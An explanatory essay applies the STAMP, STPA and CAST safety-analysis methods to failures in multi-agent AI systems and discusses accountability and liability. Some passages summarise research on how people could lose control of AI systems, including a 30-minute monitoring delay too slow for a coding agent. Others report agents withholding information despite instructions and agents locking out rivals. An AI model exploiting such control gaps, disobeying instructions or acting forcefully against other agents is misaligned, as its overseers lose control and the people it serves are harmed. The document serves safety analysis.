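The engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe while it stays within limits called safety constraints, and an accident happens when nothing keeps it within them. A broken part is only one possible cause. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the model's central claim is that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software start with unsafe interactions and poor control among parts that all work as designed.

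A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within its constraints. Its commands are control actions, and the information it receives about the process is feedback. The controller uses feedback to estimate the state of the process, and STAMP calls this estimate the process model. A thermostat's process model, for example, is the room temperature reported by its sensor, and its control action is to turn on the boiler when that temperature is low. If the sensor hangs beside a draughty window, the thermostat will overheat the room, although the sensor, thermostat and boiler all work. The process model is wrong because the sensor measures the air by the window, which is colder than the rest of the room.

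A control structure is the map of who can act on what and what feedback each controller receives. Controllers can also control other controllers, so the map may extend upwards to a company's managers and its regulator. Leveson's methods look for four types of unsafe control action:

1. The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
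3. The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long.

Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) before an accident. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, ask how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways, and work out what could cause each unsafe action. After an accident, investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). They draw the control structure as it was and ask what each controller did, what it believed, and why its action seemed right at the time.

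### A control analysis of the untested release

A CAST analysis of the online shop's untested release starts with the loss, a 50-dollar coat sold for 50 cents because the payment module and the order page used different units. The hazard was a live shop that charged the wrong amounts, and the constraint that should have prevented it is that no change goes live until a test order through the whole shop has charged the right price. The control structure had four controllers:

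| Controller | Control action | Feedback it received |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Changes the payment module | Results of that module's own tests |
| Reviewer | Recommends the change or objects | The changed lines and the writer's report |
| Approver | Accepts or rejects the change | The writer's report and the review |
| Release program | Installs the change | The approver's acceptance |

None of the feedback came from the order page, so no controller could have noticed that the two modules disagreed.

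The approver's acceptance can be unsafe in all four ways. The approver could hold back an urgent repair while customers are paying the wrong price (type 1), accept a change that nobody has tested on the whole shop (type 2), or accept the change before the test order finishes (type 3). The acceptance could also remain valid while the writer edits the code again (type 4, which concerns actions that last for some time). Only the second type happened in this case, but STPA before the release would have identified all four.

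The approver accepted the change because it believed that the reviewer had run the tests and that they covered the whole shop, but the reviewer had run nothing and the writer had tested only one module. The feedback the approver received could not correct this belief, because neither report recorded which test had run, who had run it or what it covered. Both reports would have looked much the same after a proper test. The shop's rules may have required a test to be ordered, but they made no controller responsible for ordering it.

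A failure attribution method that has to choose one agent and one step might blame the approver at step 3. The control analysis includes that step and adds the reasons for it:

| Question | Agent-and-step label | Control analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Which action let the failure through? | Approver, step 3 | The approver accepted an untested change |
| Which constraint did the release violate? | – | A full test order must succeed first |
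| Why did the action seem right? | – | The approver believed that the reviewer had run the tests |
| Why did the belief go uncorrected? | – | The reports didn't record which test ran |
| What did the design leave out? | – | A named owner for the test order |

The control analysis predicts that a better approver with the same two reports and the same duties would probably accept the change too. It also applies to future releases, since a change to the refund module could fail in the same way.

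Agent-and-step labels also leave out the harness, the software that runs the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw traces of Who&When for provider errors. In 26 of the 58 runs from Who&When's hand-designed team (45%), a content filter at the model provider had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of 25 of these runs, Who&When's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. A control analysis treats the harness as a controller, so its answer can be examined as a control action.

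Wang and colleagues also traced how errors developed in 95 failed runs from six systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that better feedback alone would often not have been enough, because some controller must also have the duty and the means to act on it.

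### Applications to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to organise the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They examine how an AI could make each part of a single control loop fail, including the controller's decision rule, its process model, its sensors and the delays between them. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They stress that every AI in a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. They deliberately chose a simple loop and leave systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, to later work.

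*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. Besides STPA, the paper uses STECA, which applies similar questions to a written plan, and FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in daily work can add up to a hazard. For STECA, it draws the control structure that AI companies' published safety frameworks and current regulations together describe.

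Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named controller: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a deployment, and reporting incidents. One controller had the authority to widen a deployment, but none had the authority to narrow it. These gaps resemble the shop's test order, which had no named owner. They caution that the companies may have assigned these tasks without naming the owners publicly.

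They also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with a coding agent. An agent making one change a minute would make 30 changes before anyone could react to the first, so even a correct command to stop would come too late.

Tetteh and colleagues studied the system closest to a pipeline of agents. They applied STPA to an AI tool that writes STPA analyses. Language models draft the analysis, a set of checks looks for errors, a voting program compares the models' versions, and a gate, which an engineer can override, controls whether the report is sent. One hazard they identified was a report being emailed while the checks still show errors.

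An early version of the voting program reported 100% disagreement when the models gave different names to the same controller. This fits the definition of an interaction failure because each model's name was sensible and the program compared the names as its designers intended. Tetteh and colleagues fixed the problem by making the program match items that share enough words.

The models in this tool work separately and don't respond to one another. None of the three studies aims to analyse agents that hand over work, negotiate or reply to each other, so the evidence that the method is useful for such systems still comes from its record in other industries and from invented examples like the shop.

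### Changing the coupling or changing the agents

Researchers can test whether a failure is due to a protocol by changing the coupling while keeping the same agents, then changing the agents while keeping the original coupling, and comparing how far the failure rate falls each time. In the dining philosophers experiment, changing the rule about which fork to take first lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate by 90 percentage points, while replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 under the old rule lowered the rate by 65 points.

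The comparison depends on the alternatives the researcher tries. A drastic change of protocol will usually look more important than a switch between two similar models. The effect of changing the protocol can also depend on the model, so a full test needs the fourth combination, the new protocol with the new model.

Another danger is that changing the coupling can also give the agents more information. If a team with an orchestrator also has more tools than the team it is compared with, a better result may come from the tools. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* controls for this by using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt in all five arrangements it tests. Each arrangement forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions without web search. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast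 and what happened (0 or 1). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| The market's own price | 0.152 | – |

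The differences are too small to establish with 100 questions. None of the ten pairs of arrangements differed significantly in a standard test. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm that revising until agreement is worse than the others, if the gaps are as large as they look. Telling the independent forecasts apart from the orchestrator would take more than a million.

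The paper also predicted, before the experiment, what kind of error each arrangement would make, and three of its five predictions held in the expected direction. One that failed was that an orchestrator would produce well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The orchestrator's calibration was among the worst. If arrangements were reliably linked to types of error, a developer could recognise a bad protocol from its results, but this experiment is only weak evidence of such a link. It also never changed the model, so it covers only half of the comparison.

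### Damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, made both comparisons on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. They deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between agents, and compared three arrangements:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to the agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
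- **Flat:** the sequential chain, plus a direct path that takes the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

The flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical. Across 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes mostly rescued different runs.

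The size of the gap depends on where the faults occurred. When the worker's evidence got lost on its way to the verifier, the flat arrangement succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either of the others. When the fault hit the request to the worker or the reply from a tool, the difference was less than one point, because the direct path had nothing useful to carry. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment hit the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, so the 53% mostly shows that a spare path helps where there is one. A network that lost messages at random points would probably produce a smaller gap.

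The choice of model mattered much more in the flat arrangement than in the other two. Of the tasks that succeeded without a fault, the flat arrangement lost between 36.8% and 61.6%, depending on the model, while the other two lost about 97% with every model. No model can use evidence it never receives, so improving the agents does little until the coupling delivers what they need. The experiment tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, so it gives little idea of how many of the lost tasks a frontier model would complete.

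Each of these runs began with a fault that the researchers introduced, so they are not interaction failures in the strict sense. They test whether a coupling can tolerate a fault, not whether it can cause a failure by itself. Some of them also show how hard a fault can be to notice. When a message was readable but lacked required evidence, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, because the next agent accepted the message.

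In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added protections to the communication without changing the agents. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 67.9% of the 106 failures. Checking the evidence and collecting it again when it looked wrong fixed the other 32.1%. Each protection fixed failures that the other could not, so a developer who knew only that "communication failed" might choose the wrong one. Neither helped when the fault affected every path the evidence could take.

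### Teams without added faults

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared couplings without damaging anything. The study, which came mainly from Google, ran nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team. The teams had the same tools and prompts as the single agents and a matched limit on the total number of steps. In the independent team, a program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. The others used an orchestrator, debate between the agents, or a mixture of the two. Average scores on two of the task sets differed sharply:

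| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Debate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

The planning tasks need a few steps in a fixed order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed. The agents shared a limit on steps, so the extra messages used up effort that the task needed. In the financial tasks, by contrast, several agents could search different sources at once.

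The results support attributing some failures to the coupling, since the same models did twice as well at planning in the mixed team as in the independent one. But the orchestrator's team was the best at financial analysis and among the worst at planning, so the failure depends on how well the protocol suits the task, and the results don't identify a coupling that is bad in general. Scores also rose with model capability in all five arrangements. A formula based on measured features of the team and the task picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, though it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

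In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work the coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

Kim and colleagues held total effort fixed, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone. The forecasting experiment let effort vary, and its three-stage arrangement used 3.6 times as much text as the independent forecasts. The first design suits a developer with a fixed budget, while the second shows what each arrangement can do when it runs as intended. A protocol could therefore look faulty in one design but work well in the other.

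### Agreement, cost and blame

Two analysts can draw different maps of the same system. In the shop, an analyst who includes only the four stages will find that nobody owned the test order. Another who includes the team behind the order page will find that nobody told that team about the switch to cents. Both are right, and fixing either problem would have prevented the failure. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts to differ and argue that the method makes their judgements open to inspection, but they didn't measure how often analysts agree, so there is no figure to compare with the agreement scores for agent-and-step labels.

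Some apparent disagreement between analysts may only be a difference in wording. In a study of language models by Tetteh and colleagues, a program found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement when it compared the models' analyses by meaning than by shared words. The analyst's ability matters too. Given the tool's design, a strong pair of models worked out all eight of the safety rules that the researchers had derived for running it, while a weaker pair worked out three.

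Tetteh and colleagues also report that the main obstacle to wider use of STPA is its cost, not doubts about its value. If each of the shop's four controllers had two control actions, an analyst would have 32 questions to answer before looking for causes. Eighty agents that can all message one another have 6,320 one-way channels. An analyst can treat agents with the same role as one controller, but would then miss failures that depend on having many copies, as when 18 agents chose the same name for their branch. If an orchestrator creates new roles as it works, the map also changes in every run.

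Language models could do some of this work. Tetteh and colleagues' tool lists every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must describe the danger of each one or justify leaving it out. The list is therefore complete for the map it starts from, but it won't include any channel missing from that map.

The most serious objection is that blaming the system can be uninformative. Some extra rule could have prevented almost any failure, so "the control structure was inadequate" is nearly always true. A useful attribution has to name the constraint that failed, the controller that should have enforced it and the feedback that the controller lacked. The analysis of the shop gives someone the specific task of deciding who places the test order.

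The shop can also test this diagnosis. If it is right, the same four agents should let fewer defects through once one of them is responsible for the test order. If the shop plants 50 similar defects and just as many get through, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. As with the repairs to ChatDev, a good result would not prove that the agents were faultless.

This kind of attribution is hardest when nobody has authority over the whole system. An analysis of the two booksellers would show that no controller kept the textbook's price reasonable, because each program controlled only its own price. Amazon could have set a ceiling, but the analysis can't establish whether that was Amazon's job.

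## Is some component at fault after all?

If a missing rule caused a failure, somebody could have written that rule. A sceptic can therefore say that an interaction failure is an ordinary mistake by a designer whom the investigator overlooked. Another sceptic can blame the agents, because a competent agent would have noticed the deadlock, the missing test or the conflicting instructions and acted. If either objection always held, no failure would count as an interaction failure.

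### Blaming whoever joined the parts

The integrator is the person or program that joins components into a system. The supplier's integrator is whoever wrote the two instructions. When a single owner controls everything, it is usually right to blame the integrator. The supplier wanted both documents to arrive, controlled both agents and could have found the circle by reading two sentences together. Blaming the integrator also helps identify the right repair, since the integrator can change the instructions.

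The deadlock still counts as an interaction failure because the person who wrote the instructions was not a component of the running system. If an orchestrator had written them, and its specification required a working plan, the same deadlock would be a component fault, even though the two waiting agents would behave the same way. This makes interaction failures harder to count, but the repair is the same in both cases.

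Integrators can often prevent failures by adding structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that gave agents complementary roles and rules about when and in what form to communicate, and concludes that this helped where the agents' own coordination fell short. But even a careful integrator would not always have thought of a rule that would have helped. On the telephone network, one developer may have finished a feature years before another wrote the one that clashed with it.

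Some extra rule could have prevented almost any failure, so a fair test of fault is whether a competent integrator would have included the missing rule, given what was known beforehand. By that test, the supplier's integrator was at fault, but some of the telephone engineers would not be.

The objection fails for the two booksellers, because no integrator joined their programs. Each seller connected its own program to a public price without needing to know that another program was doing the same. Each could have set a price ceiling, so each was arguably careless about its own shop. But neither seller was responsible for keeping the market's prices reasonable, and it isn't clear that Amazon was.

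### Would a competent agent have noticed?

Khatua and colleagues trace the failures of their paired programming agents to gaps in the agents' abilities, which gives some support to blaming the agents. Better models might close such gaps. Anthropic found that newer models merged more of their code, and that Mythos 5 nearly always ended its conflicts over incompatible instructions in a truce. Scores on Anthropic's hidden-profile test also rose with the models' general ability.

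*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found no such pattern. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds of a game in which 100 pieces of information were spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory showed who held which piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue.

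A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks on average. The table gives some models' results as a share of that number. In two other versions of the game, a program either made all the requests or answered them all, and the agents did the rest.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
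| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when a program answered their requests, so they could ask for information and finish tasks. They failed when they had to supply information to one another. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by withholding it. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests when the agents handled every step, but did much worse when a program made the requests. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, for instance by overwhelming it.

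Across all eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and performance in the game was only 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship or none. The measure of capability was also rough, because it came from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers. There is better evidence that a stronger model can coordinate worse in the comparison between o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini, which did better in the game.

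The experiment gives less reason to hope that better models will coordinate automatically, but it doesn't show that the agents were faultless. An agent that withholds free information after being told to maximise the group's revenue has disobeyed its instruction, which is a component fault. Even so, the remedies came from the designer. Telling the agents explicitly to request what they need, send when asked and submit immediately roughly doubled the output of the models that had trouble carrying out the task. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

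Other results also separate coordination from general ability. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that, among models with public weights, coordination didn't improve steadily with size, even within one family. Its agents found handovers easier than tasks that required them to act at the same moment, because a handover gave the second agent time to respond. Size is an imperfect measure of ability, but the difference between tasks again shows that coordination depends heavily on the designer's choices.

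In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Anthropic also observes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster, as when Mythos agents locked out their rivals before making peace. It concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Cemri and colleagues similarly claim that better models alone will not remove the failures in their taxonomy.

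Better models could instead make some teams unnecessary. *PACE* (2026) reports that the Google-led comparison of team arrangements found that adding agents made results worse once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task set right. In such cases, a company could avoid a deadlock between two agents by using one. *PACE* warns that such thresholds are hard to establish, partly because a team's apparent gains on harder tasks may come from extra computing. Two rival shops also can't replace their agents with a single one and still compete.

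Even an agent that notices a problem may be unable to solve it. If the supplier's contract agent worked out that both agents were waiting for each other, its instructions would still forbid it to send the contract, so the most it could do would be to report the deadlock, if it had a way to reach a person.

Competence can even make a failure last longer. A seller that fully understood why prices had risen to the monopoly level would see that it was earning more than it would under competition, so it would have no reason of its own to charge less. Blaming an agent is fair only when it had the necessary information, the power to act and instructions that allowed or required it to do so.

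### Recording that no component was at fault

Some failures cannot be blamed on either the integrator or the agents. Two telephone features may have clashed in a way that no competent developer would have foreseen, or many sellers may each have followed a reasonable pricing method. The accurate finding is then that no component was at fault, which would lead a developer to look at the connections between the parts.

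Saying that no agent was at fault risks excusing the people in charge. Romanchuk and Bondar say responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" when nobody both approved a change and understood it.

That phrase describes individual decisions and shouldn't excuse the company. Romanchuk and Bondar describe three ways a company can deal with overloaded approvers, and add that companies drift into a responsibility vacuum because it lets them avoid choosing openly. The people who run the company are responsible for not choosing, even if no reviewer or program broke a rule.

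Responsibility also depends on what people know. The supplier might be forgiven the first time a customer receives nothing. But if it investigates, finds the circular instructions and leaves them in place, it will be at fault for the next failure, even though the trace will be the same and neither agent will be faulty. A record that no component was at fault should therefore name the missing rule and the person who can add it.

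### Causing a failure and answering for it

Finding the cause of a failure means finding what to change. Whoever answers for the failure has to explain it, compensate anyone it harmed and make sure that somebody repairs the system. The same person often has to do both, but not always.

The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues gives the example of a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers over computer hardware. The company authorises the agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then realises it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The cause lies in how the company's permission system works, and the seller's agent did nothing wrong. But the seller may already be shipping the goods, and it does not care which part of the buyer's software failed. It will hold the buying company responsible,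 through the marketplace's dispute process if necessary.

An agent that causes a failure can't be held accountable for it. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability, which deter employees, don't apply to agents. They say an identifiable person should be accountable for each agent, including the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. This applies even when the agent clearly made the mistake, so a developer who proves that an agent was at fault still has to establish who is accountable for it.

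One control that Reid and colleagues list is to assign accountability to roles in advance. An organisation that does this can reply to a harmed customer before anyone has found the cause. The control depends on records that tie each agent to a named owner, and these can't be kept if several agents share one account.

A person who is made accountable for a system needs the power to stop or change it and the time to understand it. If the online shop makes its approver accountable for every release but still allows two minutes for each, it has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The owner of the whole release process is a better choice than the approver of a single change, because the owner can demand a test order.

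### Who can act

Who can prevent the next failure depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who can act | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Any agent, instruction or channel |
| Federated governance: several organisations under agreed rules | Each organisation, and whoever sets or runs the shared rules | Their own agents; the shared rules and infrastructure |
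| Open environments: no central authority | Each organisation, and groups that build voluntary standards | Their own agents; public infrastructure that others may ignore |

The supplier and the online shop both belong in the singular tier. In each case one organisation can repair everything, so it has little excuse for leaving nobody responsible for a missing rule. But a system can leave this tier without its owner noticing. If customers start sending their own agents to a company's chatbot, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

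International aviation shows how federated governance can work. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but shared international rules make it routine. Organisations whose agents trade with one another can likewise agree on what terms mean, how to settle disputes and who bears which losses. They can also require a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, which would have helped the hardware buyer.

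A marketplace is a federated system whose operator sets the rules. The operator can watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. Individual sellers have little reason to adopt such a control because they profit from high prices. The operator may not want to either if its commission rises with prices, so a regulator may have to make the operator responsible.

In an open environment, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. No authority can require every agent to carry an identity or order all of them to stop, and an agent that cheats can return under another name. An organisation can answer for its own agent and limit what that agent may do. It can also treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible adversary, or deal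 only with agents that follow a voluntary standard. But it cannot answer for harm that thousands of other people's agents cause together.

### Liability when nothing was defective

Reid and colleagues leave the law outside their framework, but they identify the gap it would have to fill, which is that a victim has no decisive contributor to pursue when harm comes from many reasonable actions. Fault-based claims fit poorly because the victim must show that a particular party was careless. Product defect claims have a similar problem if every product worked as specified.

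Nuclear law offers one way around this. Under the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty, the operator of a nuclear plant must compensate accident victims, who don't have to prove that anyone was at fault or that any part was defective. Victims generally can't sue the firms that supplied the parts. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security. The treaty assigns liability to a role before any accident happens, much as a company can assign accountability for its agents.

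A similar rule could make the supplier liable for its deadlock and the shop for its mispriced coat, whatever their agents did. It could also cover two booksellers if lawmakers treated the marketplace as the operator. The marketplace would then pay for conduct it only partly controls, and would probably restrict what sellers' programs may do. The rule requires an identifiable operator that can pay, and strangers' agents on the open internet may not have one.
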